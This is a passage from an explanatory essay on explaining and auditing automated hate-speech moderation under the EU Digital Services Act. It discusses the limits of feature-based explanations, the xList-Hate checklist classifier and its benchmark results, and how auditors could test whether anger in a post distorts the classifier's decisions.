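Regulators have more power over platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, they can require such a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, and the European Commission can order access to those algorithms. A regulator could use this access to repeat a company's ablations. It would also have to check how the company named its features and which attribution method it chose, since methods can differ in how much credit they give each feature for the same decision.

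An explanation can also become out of date. If the forum raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, it will no longer hide the clinic post, which scored 0.73. If it retrains the detector, the direction that represented anger may represent something else, and the old SAE may not fit the new activations. Because authors can complain months later, the forum would need to keep the old detector, SAE and threshold, or record the relevant values when it makes each decision.

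A pattern across many posts may also fail to explain a particular one. Suppose a detector wrongly hides 200 angry posts, each from a different user, and switching off its anger feature would restore 120 of them. The company could accurately report that the feature causes most of these errors, but if it sent that explanation to all 200 users, it wouldn't account for the posts of 80 of them. To explain an error to one user, the company has to run the test on that user's post.

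### A classifier that answers policy questions

A developer can build a classifier whose reasons already resemble rules, instead of translating internal features into reasons. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) does this by having a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about a text. The questions include whether the text targets people because of a protected characteristic, uses slurs, dehumanises a group or threatens violence. Another is whether the writer endorses the hateful message or is only quoting, reporting or joking.

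The model answers each question without seeing its other answers. A decision tree, a series of simple branches, then turns the ten answers into a label, and anyone can follow its path. For one text containing song lyrics, the path went through the answers that the text contained a slur, that the writer did not endorse the message and that the text expressed a desire for harm. It ended at the label "not hateful".

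If this system hid the landlord post, the explanation might be that the post dehumanises Muslims by comparing them to dirt. The author could reply that the phrase describes how other people treat Muslims. A moderator could then decide whether the explanation was right by reading the post, without access to the model.

These results for Mistral 24B, one of the larger models tested, compare the checklist with fine-tuning the same model on labelled examples. Each number is the chance that the classifier scores a hateful text above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

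| Training data | Test texts from the same source: checklist | Fine-tuned | Texts from other sources: checklist | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.897 | 0.910 |
| HateXplain | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.658 |
| Stormfront | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.809 |

The checklist's large advantage in the second row is probably a fluke of one training run, because the other fine-tuned language models scored between 0.79 and 0.88 there. Across all eight language models and three training sets, the checklist did better on texts from other sources in only 8 of 24 comparisons. The paper calls the checklist more robust because its performance usually falls less on unfamiliar texts, but the drop is smaller partly because the checklist usually starts from a lower level.

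In 37 of 40 comparisons, the checklist beat asking a language model directly whether a text is hateful. These comparisons slightly favour the checklist, because its decision tree learned from labelled examples, while the direct method used none.

Asking ten questions per text also takes more computation than asking one. Mistral 24B took 1.2 seconds per text to answer them on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a platform with a million posts a day would need about 14 processors running constantly, which a large company could easily afford.

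A more serious problem with the reasons is that the question about a protected target had little influence in the decision trees, even though hate speech rules usually require such a target. Girón and colleagues suggest that the other questions make this one redundant, since a text that dehumanises a group must have a target. But a classifier can then label a text as hateful without establishing that the target is protected.

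The researchers learned the tree from data because different datasets define hate speech differently. A platform has its own written policy, so it could make the protected target a fixed requirement. This would also prevent the tree from learning to ignore the requirement where annotators had ignored it.

The language model's answers can also be wrong, even when the path through the tree is easy to follow. For a post about the police and a Pride parade, it answered "yes" to the question about slurs and stereotypes, citing the word "lunatics", which the writer had aimed at critics of the police. The tree labelled the post hateful with a probability of 0.57, although the dataset's annotators had not. The researchers defend the label because the post also invokes stereotypes about Muslims, but even if they are right, the word "lunatics" is a poor reason for it.

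The checklist explains how the answers produced the label, but not how the language model arrived at each answer. The model writes a short justification before answering, but this may not reflect how it reached the answer. If anger in a post makes the model more likely to answer that the post dehumanises a group, neither the justification nor the decision tree will show this.

### Using features in an internal audit

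Internal features are better suited to finding this kind of fault than to explaining it to the user who wrote a post. A company's auditors have the model, its past versions and labelled posts. They can also treat a feature as a lead and discard it if it fails a test. A mistaken lead wastes some of their time, but a user who is given a mistaken reason could lose an appeal because of it.

The auditors could test whether anger distorts the answer about dehumanisation by collecting harmless complaints that wrongly received a "yes", setting the anger feature to its average value in calm complaints, and counting how many answers change to "no". Repeating the test on posts that really are dehumanising would show how much abuse the system would miss if it relied less on anger.

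Next, the auditors would rewrite the harmless complaints in a calmer tone without changing the facts. If the answers changed in both tests, that would be good evidence that anger was the cause. The auditors could then reword the question or add training examples, and measure each group's error rates on new posts. If those rates didn't improve, the explanation would have been of little use, even if it was accurate.

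Such an audit would also help a company meet its legal duties. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess every year how their services, including their moderation systems, might harm freedom of expression or lead to discrimination. They must also publish indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation for each official EU language. These duties concern patterns across many posts, which feature searches can help to find. For example, an audit could show whether the remaining mistakes in Meta's new system fall mainly on particular languages or on people who report discrimination, which can't be determined from an average improvement of 13%.

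A company may be reluctant to publish its auditors' findings, and it can choose which features they examine. Outside auditors would need access to the model's activations, and they should choose their own sample of posts before seeing the company's results.
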